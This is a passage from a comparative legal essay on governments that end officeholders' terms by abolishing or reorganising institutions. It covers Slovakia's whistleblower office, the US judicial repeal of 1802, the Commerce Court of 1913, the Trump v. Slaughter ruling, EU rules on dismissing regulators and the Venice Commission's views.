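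Žilinka's objections had some influence on the text. He wrote to the speaker of parliament on 26 November and again on 4 December, and the coalition's late amendment removed several provisions he had criticised. But it kept the abolition and the termination clause, which he had also opposed. In February 2026 he sent the Constitutional Court an unsolicited opinion asking it to rule the law unconstitutional, which may have made the coalition less confident of winning the case.

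The ombudsman, Dobrovodský, supported a suspension in a statement to the court on 15 December, two days before the judges ordered one. His longer opinion is dated 5 March, the day after Fico's announcement, so it cannot have caused the repeal. It was more cautious than Žilinka's. Dobrovodský accepted that parliament may reorganise an institution, but asked whether it could have done so without ending the terms of the leaders already elected.

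The delayed EU payment is the explanation that best fits the dates. On 12 February the deputy prime minister's office disclosed that approval of Slovakia's sixth payment from the EU recovery fund, worth €590 million, was not yet on the agenda of the responsible EU committee. According to TASR's *UOO*, the reason was said to be the changes to the whistleblower office, which Slovakia had set up with money from its recovery plan. The coalition had kept the suspended law for eight weeks without repealing it, but abandoned it within three weeks of the news about the payment.

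The court's order still mattered because the Commission intended to wait for the Constitutional Court's decision, so the payment now depended on a lawsuit with no fixed end. STVR's *Lawmakers Repealed Law Establishing Office that Was Intended to Replace UOO* reports that the coalition gave this as one of its reasons for repealing the law. Repeal was a way to end the uncertainty instead of defending the law and continuing to wait for the money.

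Without the suspension, Dlugošová would have lost her post on 1 January, six weeks before the payment problem became public. Parliament might still have changed course to get the money, but it would then have had to bring her back, perhaps by displacing a successor with a term of her own. The money probably explains why parliament repealed the law, since the coalition could otherwise have kept defending it and waited for a final ruling, hoping to win.

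Opposition politicians also mentioned both causes. TASR's *PS* (2026) reported that Zuzana Števulová of Progressive Slovakia credited her party's petition for the suspension and said the party had warned about the recovery money.

### EU funds as pressure

Withholding money can work much faster than a lawsuit like the one over Jóri's removal. It also affects the whole government, including ministers who have no quarrel with the official. In Slovakia, funding for other projects came to depend on a dispute that had begun with the interior ministry.

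Few institutions have this protection. The whistleblower office had it because its creation was part of an EU-funded plan. The office had warned during the legislative process that abolishing it could raise doubts about whether Slovakia was meeting the plan's conditions. A court, regulator or broadcaster outside such a plan cannot give the same warning, and even the whistleblower office may lose this protection after the EU's last payment.

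One can also object that the pressure came before any court had found a breach of EU law. An elected parliament had passed the law twice, and a delay would have hurt the people who stood to benefit from the money, most of whom had no say. If a pending case can hold up hundreds of millions of euros, a government may have to abandon a lawful reform because it cannot afford to wait for the judgment.

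The objection is weaker here because Slovakia had accepted the office as part of its commitments, then tried to abolish it before receiving all the money. EU officials also had a direct interest in the office, since whistleblowers can reveal the misuse of EU funds. The Commission said it would wait for a Slovak court instead of treating its own judgment as final. A published deadline for deciding on the payment would have made the pressure easier to defend, because the government could then have weighed the consequences of waiting.

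### Repeal without a ruling

Parliament repealed the law on 17 March through an amendment to the Criminal Code that also made damaging war graves a crime. The opposition party SaS had wanted a separate bill and feared that the coalition would do "a good thing" in an improper way, according to TASR's *SaS Submits Own Bill to Repeal Law on UOO Transformation*. Pellegrini signed the amendment on 23 March. His office said the outcome showed that his veto had been right, TASR's *President Signs Amendment to Penal Code That Scraps Replacement of UOO* reported.

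The Constitutional Court never decided whether the fast-track procedure was constitutional, whether the law was general enough or whether parliament could end the two terms early. On 6 May it closed the case because Slovak law requires it to stop reviewing a law that is no longer valid, as it explained in *Uznesenie Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky PL. ÚS 19/2025-152*. It can make an exception if a later law keeps the substance of the disputed rules, but parliament had completely repealed the law under review.

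The deputies might have lost on the last of these points, given the same court's sceptical remarks in the broadcaster's case in February 2026. Unlike the broadcaster's head, they could argue that the constitution's protection of public office covered the whistleblower office's leaders, as Žilinka thought. But the suspension does not show that the court would ultimately have protected Dlugošová's term.

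The European Court of Justice did not rule on the law either. The Commission opened its proceedings in January because it feared a breach of the whistleblower directive and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It closed them in July, saying that Slovakia had repealed the disputed changes before they could take effect, according to ta3's *Eurokomisia ukončila konanie voči Slovensku. Ocenila, že štát bleskovo zrušil rušenie ÚOO* (2026). The Commission credited its own "quick intervention" and constructive talks with the Slovak authorities.

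A later parliament could therefore try again without a judgment against it, and might choose an earlier starting date. The attempt may also make future chairs more cautious, because they will remember what happened after the office fined a minister. Dlugošová's office does not seem to have become more cautious. On 12 October 2026 Šutaj Eštok said he had asked prosecutors to withdraw protection from a group of police officers around the investigator Ján Čurilla, because the case behind it was closed and "made up". The office publicly criticised him the next day, according to STVR's *Interior Minister Criticized Over Call to Withdraw Police Officers Whistleblower Status*. It said that protection normally lasts for three years after criminal proceedings end, and that only the procedure set by law can end it sooner.

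## United States courts abolished in 1802 and 1913

In March 1802 Congress abolished sixteen federal judgeships. In April it cancelled the Supreme Court's next term, so the justices did not sit again until 1803. The Court therefore had no opportunity to suspend the law before it took effect, whereas Slovakia's Constitutional Court suspended the law against the whistleblower office two weeks before it would have taken effect.

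On paper, the judges who lost their posts had better protection than András Jóri or Zuzana Dlugošová, whose terms were set by ordinary statutes. Under the US Constitution, federal judges hold office "during good behaviour", which means for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them.

### The judgeships of 1801

The Constitution created only the Supreme Court and let Congress decide whether to have lower federal courts. In 1789 Congress set up circuit courts as the main trial courts but gave them no judges of their own. Supreme Court justices had to travel around the country to hold these courts with local district judges. The justices complained about the travel and about trying cases they might later hear on appeal, according to *The Judiciary Act of 1801*, a history by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency.

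Congress was already debating a reform of the federal courts when President John Adams and his Federalist party lost the election of 1800. The Federalists wanted a strong national government with strong courts. Thomas Jefferson's Republicans (not the modern party) wanted the states to do most of the governing and state courts to hear most cases. They also had a new reason to distrust federal judges, since the government had recently prosecuted several of Adams's opponents under the Sedition Act of 1798.

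On 13 February 1801, less than three weeks before Jefferson took office, the outgoing Federalist majority passed the Judiciary Act. It created six regional circuit courts with sixteen judges, ended the Supreme Court justices' duty to travel to hear circuit cases, and let federal courts hear every case arising under federal law. Adams filled most of the new seats before he left, and his opponents called the appointees the "midnight judges".

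The Federalists had wanted most of these changes for a decade, so the Act was not just a way to find jobs for allies. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Midnight Judges* finds little evidence that the appointees were party hacks. Three were already district judges, and others had sat on state courts. But the Federalists had just lost an election and had an obvious interest in filling posts for life, and reform did not require Adams to choose the judges himself.

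Six of President John Adams's nominees declined judgeships under the Judiciary Act of 1801, some because they expected the Republicans to repeal it. The threat of abolition therefore affected who became a judge before any judge had lost a seat.

The 1801 Act had also abolished courts, including the district courts of Kentucky and Tennessee. Their two judges joined the new circuit court for the region, and no sitting judge lost office. The Federalists had therefore shown, a year before the repeal, that Congress could close a court and keep its judges.

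### The repeal

In December 1801 Jefferson invited Congress to reconsider the court system, especially the part "recently erected", and sent it a count he had ordered of federal cases. Senator John Breckinridge of Kentucky moved the repeal in January. Jefferson had to submit a corrected count in February, while Congress was still debating, and Congress passed the repeal on 8 March 1802.

The repeal act ended the 1801 Act from 1 July and brought back the earlier courts. It contained no termination clause and did not mention the sixteen judges. A second act, on 29 April, kept six circuits but required the justices to travel them again, and moved pending cases to the restored courts.

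The Republicans argued that the federal courts had too few cases to justify sixteen more judges. They also thought travelling kept the justices familiar with the laws of different states and with ordinary people. The Federalists replied that the travel would discourage older and more experienced lawyers from joining the Supreme Court.

The argument about caseloads was reasonable at the time. Congress did not create separate circuit judges again until 1869, when the courts had much more work after the Civil War. The Republicans also gained no new posts to fill, because the work went to sitting district judges and to justices whom Washington or Adams had appointed. In Hungary and Slovakia, by contrast, the government's side chose the successors. The repeal still removed judges whom the new majority regarded as opponents.

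### Whether a judge can outlast the court

Two parts of the Constitution seemed to conflict. One lets Congress establish lower courts "from time to time", and the other lets judges keep their offices "during good behaviour". The Republicans reasoned that a power to establish courts must include a power to abolish them, and that a judge's office ended with his court. On this reading, the good behaviour clause protected a judge only while his office existed.

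The Federalists relied on the guarantee of tenure, which covers lower-court judges as well as Supreme Court justices. Congress could not vote to dismiss a well-behaved judge, so they argued that it could not remove him by abolishing his court either. According to Oxford University Press' *Senate Debate on the Repeal Act of 1802*, the repeal set off the first extensive American debate about the power of courts to strike down laws. Federalists also insisted that judges who depended on Congress could not use that power against it.

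Charles Lee, a lawyer who challenged the repeal in court, made the Federalist case most fully. He accepted that Congress could change a court's powers, but not that it could abolish the court if this deprived a judge of his office. The guarantee of tenure was meant to protect judges from party spirit in elected assemblies as well as from presidents. He thought lower judges needed it even more than Supreme Court justices did, because only lower judges tried capital cases.

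If abolishing a court always ends its judges' tenure, a majority in Congress can remove any lower-court judge by closing that judge's court and opening another the next day. But if Congress can never close a court whose judges still have tenure, a party that has lost an election can create fifty courts in its last week in power, and no later Congress can abolish them while those judges remain in office.

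A third possibility fits both parts of the Constitution better. Congress could close the court but leave the judge in office, with his salary and other judicial work. Lee's opponent, a lawyer named Gantt, observed in the same lawsuit that a judge's office does not necessarily end because his court does. The removed judges asked Congress for this arrangement in a petition for new duties and their pay, but Congress did not act on it.

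The third approach may require the public to pay judges it does not need. The U.S. Supreme Court gave a similar reason in 1890 for ruling against the naval cadet who claimed an office for life. But sixteen judges' salaries are a small expense compared with those of a whole wartime officer corps, and the Constitution promised the judges their tenure, while the cadet's claim rested only on a statute.

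### What *Stuart v. Laird* decided

A debtor, not one of the judges, brought the challenge that reached the Supreme Court. John Laird, acting for a Scottish trading firm, had sued Hugh Stuart of Virginia and won in one of the new circuit courts in December 1801. To satisfy the judgment, a marshal seized seven enslaved people from Stuart, then accepted a bond guaranteeing their delivery for sale at a Richmond tavern on 20 April 1802. Stuart did not deliver them. By the time Laird asked for judgment on the bond in December 1802, Congress had abolished the court that had ruled for him, so he had to go to the restored court.

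Stuart argued in his defence that only the original court could enforce the bond. In his written plea, he said that this court no longer existed. Lee, who represented him in the Supreme Court, argued instead that the repeal was unconstitutional, so the old court still existed, its judges were still in office, and the case had never moved.

Other Federalist lawyers had made similar claims that autumn, but usually withdrew them after a private talk with the justice holding the local court, according to Oxford University Press's *Stuart v. Laird*. Chief Justice John Marshall, who was holding the court in Richmond, rejected Stuart's claim without a written opinion, which allowed Stuart to appeal.

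The Supreme Court ruled for Laird in *Stuart v. Laird* on 2 March 1803. Marshall took no part because he had tried the case. Justice William Paterson's opinion, only a few paragraphs long, held that Congress may set up whatever lower courts it thinks proper and may transfer a case from one to another. It also held that Supreme Court justices may hold circuit courts without a separate appointment, because they had done so since 1789 and the practice had been accepted.

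Paterson did not mention the sixteen judges or say that Congress could remove them. Gantt had urged the Court to leave that question aside, arguing that the power to deprive a judge of his office had "nothing at all to do" with the case because Congress could move a lawsuit from the judges' court to another even if they were still in office. Lee had tried to preempt this argument by saying that Congress had meant to transfer cases only from courts that had ceased to exist, so the transfer failed if the old court survived. Paterson did not respond to that point.

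Later accounts sometimes describe the ruling more broadly. The Federal Judicial Center describes it as holding that no words in the Constitution restrained Congress from reforming the courts as it had done. In the opinion, the statement about "no words in the Constitution" refers only to moving a case between courts. Oxford University Press's account is more accurate: the justices did not decide whether Congress could repeal the 1801 Act.

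The justices did not doubt their power to strike down unconstitutional laws, which they had established in *Marbury v. Madison* that same year. But they had reason to be cautious, because the restored courts had been working for months and a ruling for the old judges would have put every decision since July 1802 in doubt. Some people alleged that Congress had cancelled the Court's term to prevent an early ruling on the repeal. Whatever the motive, the delay made a ruling against Congress much more disruptive. The same would have been true in Slovakia if the new office had opened before the judges met.

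In 1803 Justice Samuel Chase, an outspoken Federalist, criticised the repeal before a grand jury in Maryland, saying that abolishing the judgeships had undermined the independence of the courts. His remarks led the House of Representatives to impeach him, though most of the charges concerned his conduct of political trials. The Senate acquitted him. Chase was more partisan than András Baka, the Hungarian court president who lost his post after criticising judicial reforms. But Congress had to accuse Chase openly and he could answer the charges, a protection Baka lacked.

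### The court replaced in 1863

Congress created the Circuit Court of the District of Columbia in Adams's last weeks in office, two weeks after the Judiciary Act. The court survived the 1802 repeal, and its judges kept their commissions. On 3 March 1863, during the Civil War, Congress abolished the court and removed its three judges, who also held office during good behaviour. The same act created a new Supreme Court of the District of Columbia with four seats.

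This case is closer to the European ones than the 1802 repeal was, because new people took over the old court's work. The main target seems to have been one judge, William Matthews Merrick. He had issued a writ of habeas corpus, an order to bring a detained person before a court, for an underage Union soldier, and the authorities had placed Merrick under house arrest. The Federal Judicial Center's *Supreme Court of the District of Columbia, 1863-1936* notes that there was little evidence of actual disloyalty.

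Congress could have impeached Merrick if it believed he was disloyal, but it would then have had to prove the charge. Abolishing the court removed him without that proof, and removed two colleagues as well. Merrick became a judge of the replacement court in 1885, but this was 22 years too late to help anyone who had needed an independent judge during the war.

Since then, Congress has reassigned the judges of courts it closes. For example, when it abolished the circuit courts, effective January 1, 1912, their judges stayed on the courts of appeals.

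### The Commerce Court

Congress established the Commerce Court in 1910 to hear challenges to orders of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. The court opened in February 1911 with five judges. President William Howard Taft also wanted extra judges to help busy appeal courts, so each judge was appointed to a federal court of appeals and assigned to the Commerce Court for up to five years. When the assignment ended, he would continue as an appeal judge, and the Chief Justice would assign another appeal judge to replace him on the Commerce Court.

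The Commerce Court overturned many of the commission's orders, and the Supreme Court overturned many of the Commerce Court's decisions. Democrats in Congress saw the court as a threat to railway regulation, according to the encyclopedia entry *Commerce Court*. In July 1912 the House impeached one of the court's judges, Robert Archbald. Within a month Congress voted to abolish the court, but Taft vetoed the bill.

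His successor, Woodrow Wilson, supported it. An act of 22 October 1913 closed the court at the end of that year and gave its work to the district courts. The Federal Judicial Center's *Commerce Court, 1910-1913* reports that a majority of the House and a large minority of the Senate did not want to keep the judges, but the final act let them continue during good behaviour. The Senate had already removed Archbald in January 1913, after a trial. The other four continued to serve on the appeal courts to which the Chief Justice assigned them. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Donegan v. Dyson* (1925) that these judges still had a circuit judge's full powers when the Chief Justice sent them to another court.

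Congress thus dealt with the charges against Archbald separately from its abolition of the unpopular court. His colleagues did not lose their careers because of him or because Congress disliked the court's rulings. The European Court of Justice later required something similar of Hungary, holding that its reorganisation could not justify ending a commissioner's term early.

Reassigning the judges in 1913 was easy because each already had a permanent job on another court. A regulator whose only appointment is to the closed body is harder to reassign. The four judges also lost the work Congress had created their court to do, and railway companies had to take their complaints to different judges. Reassignment protects a judge from punishment for past decisions, but Congress can still use abolition to change who decides future cases. That drawback seems acceptable, since a country must be able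 to close a specialised court that works badly.

The rule also depends on Congress's restraint. *Stuart v. Laird* did not decide whether a judge keeps his office when his court is abolished, and most of the House in 1913 would have been willing to end the judges' tenure.

### Who can abolish an executive agency

Members of federal agencies don't have the constitutional guarantee that judges have. Congress creates agencies by statute and can abolish them the same way, as it did with the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995. A president may recommend a reorganisation and sign or veto the bill, but only Congress can close an agency it has created.

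For much of the twentieth century, Congress gave presidents part of this power through a series of Reorganization Acts, each with an expiry date. The acts let presidents merge agencies, move functions between them and abolish some of them. The last authority ended in 1984, and Congress has since refused requests from presidents of both parties to renew it, as the Constitutional Accountability Center (2026) recounts in a court brief. Donald Trump acknowledged in his 2018 reform plan that larger changes would need legislation.

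In his second term, Trump ordered a "critical transformation of the Federal bureaucracy" without such authority. The Center, a progressive legal group, wrote its brief in July 2026 to support employees whom the Departments of Homeland Security and the Interior had dismissed in large numbers. The Center argues that the dismissals were an unlawful reorganisation, but it accepts that presidents may manage staff and set priorities without asking Congress. An agency with no staff still exists in law but cannot do its job, and it is hard to say when ordinary management becomes abolition.

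### Whether at-will removal makes abolition unnecessary

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, writing that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he did not accuse them of any of these. Slaughter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three.

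In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president. In his view, officials who use that power act for the president, who must be able to dismiss them so that voters can hold him responsible for what they do. The majority considered the Federal Trade Commission to be using executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the Constitution does not prohibit limits on removal and that Congress and presidents had built agencies on this understanding for well over a century.

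The ruling removed the commissioners' protection but left the commission and its powers intact. The reverse happened in 1913, when Congress abolished the Commerce Court but its judges kept their tenure. If a president only wants different people at such an agency, abolishing it would be slower than dismissing them, because abolition takes an act of Congress. He would also lose the agency's powers until a new law gave them to somebody else. By the time of the ruling, the commission had two members left, both Republicans. Trump's two dismissals had a similar effect to the merger Hungary needed in 2010 to get a media regulator without opposition members.

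Dismissing an agency's members doesn't repeal its duties, however. A president who wants to end consumer protection law still needs Congress, and a successor who disagrees can appoint new members and resume enforcement. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present before an agency acts. That would stop a president from running a commission with one or two loyal members, but it would also let a president shut the agency down in practice by dismissing enough members.

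Congress may now have more reason to abolish or break up agencies, because powers it meant for independent boards have passed to the president. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, doubted that Congress would have granted so much power if it had expected this. He also explained that the power will be hard to take back, because a president will want to keep it and can veto a repeal. Congress delegated the power by simple majorities but would probably need two-thirds of both houses to reclaim it.

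Abolition still matters for officials who remain protected from dismissal. The majority left open whether the judges of specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court, can keep their protection. Governors of the Federal Reserve kept theirs in *Trump v. Cook*, though *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling more narrowly, as a finding that the administration had not let a governor argue her case. Either way, a president cannot simply dismiss a governor over a disagreement about interest rates. But a statute created the Federal Reserve, so Congress could replace it with another central bank and leave the governors out. A president who wanted this would need a majority in both houses, as Jefferson had in 1802.

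## What the cases share, and the rules written in response

The table compares the nine main cases. The time runs from the first public proposal if its date is known, and otherwise from the adoption of the law.

| Case | Legal instrument | Time until the term ended | Same tasks afterwards? | Could incumbents finish? | Who chose the successor | Did anyone return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary's data protection commissioner, 2011 | New constitution and its transitional provisions | Over eight months from adoption | Essentially | No | President, on the prime minister's proposal | No |
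| Hungary's Supreme Court president, 2011 | Transitional provisions to the constitution | About six weeks | Mostly | No, but he stayed a judge | Parliament | Not to the court; head of state since 2026 |
| Hungary's media regulators, 2010 | Statute | Some months | Yes, combined | No | Prime minister and parliament | One former board member led the new authority |
| Spain's regulators, 2013 | Statute and government decrees | Four months from adoption | Yes, combined | No | Government | Two, in 2017 |
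| Poland's public media, 2023 | Shareholder's resolutions | Under two hours for the dismissals, eight days to liquidation | Yes | No | Culture minister | No |
| Slovakia's broadcaster, 2024 | Statute | Under four months | Almost entirely | No | Speaker of parliament, then a new council | Not the director-general; a former council chair joined the new council |
| Slovakia's whistleblower office, 2025 | Statute, suspended and then repealed | Under six weeks (planned) | Yes, plus one | No | Speaker, then parliament (planned) | The chair never left |
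| US circuit judges, 1802 | Statute | Under six months | Yes | No | Nobody; sitting judges took the work | No |
| US Commerce Court, 1913 | Statute | Ten weeks from adoption | Yes | Yes, as appeal judges | Nobody; district courts took the work | The judges never left the bench |

Only the Commerce Court's judges could keep their tenure. No sole head of an institution who lost the post got it back, but Spain's two regulators returned to seats on a larger board.

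### Signs of a disguised removal

The old body's work continued in all nine cases, including the Commerce Court's, so the fact that a new body does the same work is weak evidence that the old one was closed to remove its officeholders, unless new people are doing that work.

An institution's tasks can also change when the reorganization is really a removal. A merger gives the new body more tasks than the old one had, and a split gives each new body fewer. In December 2021, Georgia's parliament split up the State Inspector's Service, which investigated torture and other ill-treatment by law enforcement officers and also supervised data protection. Parliament abolished the Service in an accelerated procedure, without telling its head beforehand, and divided its work between two new agencies, according to the Social Justice Center, a Georgian human rights group. The official reason was that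 the Service's mandate was too broad, which is sensible because police violence and data protection have little to do with each other. Together, the new agencies did all of the inspector's old job, but she was no longer in office.

A successor clause and a termination clause look worse together than either does alone, because the combination keeps the files, staff, budget and duties and removes only the people at the top. But almost any law that closes a public body needs a successor clause, if only so that someone pays its debts. In May 2026 Hungary's new majority proposed making the state the legal successor of certain public foundations if they were dissolved. The explanatory memorandum cited the protection of creditors, as Telex's *Viktor Orbán would never be able to serve as prime minister again* (2026) reported. Protecting creditors is a good reason for the clause, whatever one thinks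 of the foundations. A government can also remove people without a termination clause. The US repeal act of 1802 had none, and Poland's culture minister did not need one to remove people.

The lack of a transitional arrangement is probably the best of these signs, because one is usually so easy to provide. But one has to check whom an arrangement covers. Hungary's courts act of 2011 protected other court leaders but not the Supreme Court's president, and Spain's merger law had many transitional rules but none for board members' terms. The sign is also misleading when a government is open about its aim. The new majority in Hungary openly wanted different people on the Media Council, so its media law of June 2026 did not let the members finish their terms. One can object to that, but the removal was not disguised.

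Haste is an imperfect sign that a government wants to finish before a court or the public can object. Hungary removed its data protection commissioner slowly, and the law it passed quickly three months later protected his successor. According to the European Court of Justice, parliament passed that law within four weeks of the European Commission's formal warning of 7 March 2012.

A recent conflict with the incumbent gives the government a motive, as it did with Hungary's chief justice and Slovakia's whistleblower office. But an official who does her job properly will probably have come into conflict with somebody in the government, so a conflict is easy to find afterwards. Congress was in open conflict with the Commerce Court and still kept its judges in office, while the two Spanish regulators won their case without having to show any conflict. An official who expects a merger might also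 pick a fight with the minister so that losing her post looks like revenge.

Because each sign can mislead, it helps to ask what was wrong with the old institution. A government that is repairing a failing body should be able to describe the failure. In Georgia's case, ODIHR, the OSCE's human rights office, found that the lawmakers' explanatory notes cited no research and no proven conflict of interest or malfunction, according to Civil.ge's *ODIHR Urges Georgia to Suspend State Inspector Dissolution*.

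### EU rules on early dismissal

The European Union has no general rule against abolishing and replacing an institution, but it has separate rules on dismissing the heads of particular kinds of body. It adopted the four discussed here after the 2014 ruling on Hungary's data protection commissioner. None of the four mentions reorganisation, and they exclude it as a ground for dismissal only by listing the grounds that are permitted.

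Article 53 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how the terms of data protection authority members can end. According to CNPD's *Chapter VI*, a copy of the text from Luxembourg's data protection authority, a state may dismiss a member "only in cases of serious misconduct" or if the member no longer meets the conditions for the job. Reorganisation is not a ground for dismissal. However, a member's duties can also end through "compulsory retirement, in accordance with the law of the Member State concerned", and a parliament that cannot abolish a post might abuse this provision by lowering the retirement age.

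Article 7 of the European Union's Electronic Communications Code, *Directive (EU) 2018/1972* (2018), allows a state to dismiss telecommunications regulators only if they no longer meet conditions "laid down in national law before their appointment". It also requires a term of at least three years, a public decision with reasons, and court review of the facts as well as the law. The article does not mention mergers, although the Spanish dispute over one had ended the year before.

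The older directive, which applied in the Spanish case, required only that conditions for dismissal be "laid down in advance in national law", as EU Law Radar quotes it. A parliament could therefore add a condition in March, dismiss a sitting regulator under it in April, and argue that the condition came in advance of the dismissal. The Code prevents this by barring dismissal on grounds added by a law passed during the regulator's term.

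Competition authorities had no such protection at the time of the Spanish merger, but the European Union's Directive 2019/1 now protects them. Its *Article 4 Independence* forbids dismissing a competition authority's decision-makers "for reasons related to the proper performance of their duties" and allows dismissal only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. Here too, a reorganisation is an unlawful ground for dismissal only because it isn't listed. National law must set the conditions "in advance", as in the old telecommunications directive, so competition officials are slightly less safe from a condition added during their terms.

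The European Media Freedom Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1083* (2024), is the newest of the four. Its Article 5 has applied to the heads and management boards of public broadcasters since 8 August 2025. A state may dismiss them early "only exceptionally", if they no longer meet conditions that national law set in advance. The state must justify the decision and notify them first, and they must be able to challenge it in court. Again the text does not mention reorganisation.

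Article 5 does not clearly cover abolition. It regulates "decisions on dismissal", and a government could argue that a statute closing a broadcaster contains no such decision. That argument should fail, because notice and court review would offer little protection if parliament could avoid both by legislating. The European Court had already refused to let Hungary end a protected term through its constitution. Article 5 also names only managers, so if it had applied in Slovakia in 2024, it would have covered the broadcaster's director-general but perhaps not its council. A council member could cite the preamble, which refers more broadly to people or bodies that help determine editorial policy.

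### Enforcing the Media Freedom Act

The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) stresses in *Pressure on Public Media* (2025) that Article 5 binds member states. Enrico Albanesi, a law professor at the University of Genoa, argues that an ordinary national court cannot simply set aside a domestic law that conflicts with Article 5, because the article is too general to apply until the state has passed rules of its own. The court can ask the European Court for an interpretation, the Commission can bring a case, and in some countries the constitutional court can strike the law down. A manager's term may well end before any of these steps helps her.

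Slovakia's Constitutional Court took the first of these routes in February 2026 by sending its questions about the replaced broadcaster to Luxembourg. The next month the European Board for Media Services, made up of national media regulators, issued its first statement since it began meeting in February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Media Board statement on developments concerning the Slovak Council for Media Services*. The Media Board (2026) raised concerns about the dismissal of the chief executive of Slovakia's media regulator. Under an older directive that the Media Freedom Act refers to, a state may dismiss such officials only on conditions it has set in advance. The board only advises, so its statement could embarrass the Slovak authorities but could not reinstate anyone.

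Hungary's media law of June 2026 is a more awkward case. It ended the terms of the heads of two public media organisations overnight, with no individual decision about either. That is hard to reconcile with Article 5, which had applied for more than ten months by then, even if both heads had been thoroughly partisan. The Commission does not seem to have been very worried about the new government's removals in general, judging by Euronews' *EU far right cries foul, but Commission unfazed by Magyar's 'purgatorium'* (2026). If it overlooks a clause like this because it prefers the new government to the old one, the next government it takes to court will bring that up.

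### What the EU rules leave out

These rules cover the ending of a term more fully than they cover who makes the next appointment. Slovakia moved the power to appoint and dismiss the head of its energy regulator from the president to the government. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this did not in itself break EU electricity law, according to its *Press Release No 71/20* (2020). A replacement law can therefore respect the incumbent's term and still give the government the power to choose the successor.

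Officials in fields without a dismissal rule have to rely on broader principles. When Slovakia tried to abolish its whistleblower office, the Whistleblowing International Network, a campaign group, cited the principle of non-regression, which forbids EU members to weaken their existing protection of the rule of law. According to a European Parliament resolution (2026), the European Public Prosecutor's Office also warned the Commission in November 2025 that the plan might be incompatible with the rule of law. Such a principle could protect almost any institution. But it is much vaguer than a list of grounds for dismissal, so a government can always reply that its new body will protect the rule of law better than the old one.

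### The Venice Commission's position

The Venice Commission can't strike down a law, but it has addressed the practice more directly than EU legislation has. Its main statement is its 2023 *Opinion on the Law on the Special Investigation Service*, about the two agencies that replaced Georgia's State Inspector's Service. According to Civil.ge's *Venice Commission*, the commission found the dismissal of the inspector and her deputies at odds with the rule of law, called for effective remedies to prevent a repetition, and criticised parliament for passing the laws quickly and without real debate. The recommendations that Civil.ge lists would improve the two new agencies, for example through better procedures for choosing their heads, but would not bring back the old Service. The commission thus treated the reorganisation and the early end of the inspector's term as separate issues.

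OSCE/ODIHR's *Opinion on the Legislative Amendments on the State Inspector's Service of Georgia* recommended letting the inspector and her deputies serve their full terms unless there were "legal or other compelling reasons" against it. It did not explain how they could do so after parliament had split their office in two. According to Civil.ge, Georgia's Constitutional Court held that judges must examine whether the legislature tried to reduce the harm to officials whose terms a reform would cut short, and that offering the inspector the leadership of the new data protection agency might have been the mildest option. She would have lost her role in investigating the police, but no one could have claimed that there was no post left for her.

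The Venice Commission will consider Hungary's removals at its session on 11 and 12 December 2026. Both Tamás Sulyok, the removed head of state, and Péter Magyar's government have put questions to it (Sereg, *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*, 2026). In October Fidesz politicians gave the commission's delegation a legal analysis arguing that July's constitutional amendment breached European standards (Gondola, *A Velencei Bizottság vizsgálja a Tisza-kormány joggyakorlatát*, 2026). In 2011 a Fidesz government had promised the commission not to use transitional rules to end terms unduly, and the party's majority broke that promise within six months. Fidesz therefore has little credibility as a defender of fixed terms, but its legal argument could still be right.

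### Whether fixed terms bind later legislatures

The main objection to all these rules is democratic. People vote for a new parliament partly so that it will change public bodies that work badly. If the old majority can fill a regulator with its own people for nine years, and the new majority cannot dismiss them or close the regulator, the election loses some of its effect. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1890 when it held that one legislature cannot take away its successor's power to revoke. EU rules make the problem worse because a single national parliament cannot repeal them.

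A transitional arrangement resolves much of this, because it lets parliament change the institution at once and replace its head later. Parliament can immediately merge the regulator, move its staff, rewrite the law it applies and shorten the terms of future heads. A sitting head who is incompetent or corrupt can still be removed for cause. The constraint is also mutual, since a party that accepts its opponents' appointees now can ask its opponents to do the same after it loses power.

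This doesn't fully answer the objection. A head who dislikes the reform can delay it in many small ways, and a minister may find this hard to prove. The wait can also be long. Hungary's data protection commissioner had less than three years left, but a government that has just taken office may face someone with eight, and could lose the next election without ever making an appointment. Staggered terms on a board address that problem better than abolition, because each new parliament gets to choose someone. If an institution's work really has ended, it makes little sense to keep its officeholders in place. Compensation or another public post seems enough, since no future decisions depend on who holds the old one.

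### When the incumbents are the problem

A transitional arrangement makes sense if the incumbent is independent, or at least harmless. If the last government chose her to obstruct the next one, letting her finish her term preserves the fault that the reform should correct. Poland's government made this argument about public television, and Hungary's has made it about much of the state. The Hungarian government says that Fidesz reshaped the constitution in a way that "prevents meaningful political change even after the party has left office", as quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Magyar's constitutional overhaul tests Hungary's path from Orbán era*.

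Removal for cause may not help in these cases, because somebody has to decide whether there is a cause. Human Rights Watch noted in June 2026 that Hungary's constitution already allowed the president to be impeached, but that the Constitutional Court would conduct the proceedings. Magyar wanted that court's president, Péter Polt, to leave as well. The usual grounds for removal also fit such cases badly, because it is difficult to convict someone of misconduct for failing to oppose laws. Magyar's complaint was that Sulyok had not stood in the way of Orbán's antidemocratic measures, according to *Hungary's president signs a constitutional amendment ending his term* (Spike, 2026).

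It is often unclear how much harm a hostile incumbent would do. In May a commentator for Verfassungsblog (2026) warned that Sulyok could cause an unprecedented constitutional crisis, because new laws and constitutional amendments needed his approval. In July parliament sent him the amendment that ended his term, and he signed it on the last day allowed, while complaining that the government had trampled on the rule of law. Since he signed that, he might have signed most other reforms too. But the government could not have known this in advance, and it had little time to find out because, as Jaraczewski pointed out, some of the EU money that Orbán's government had failed to unlock was about to expire.

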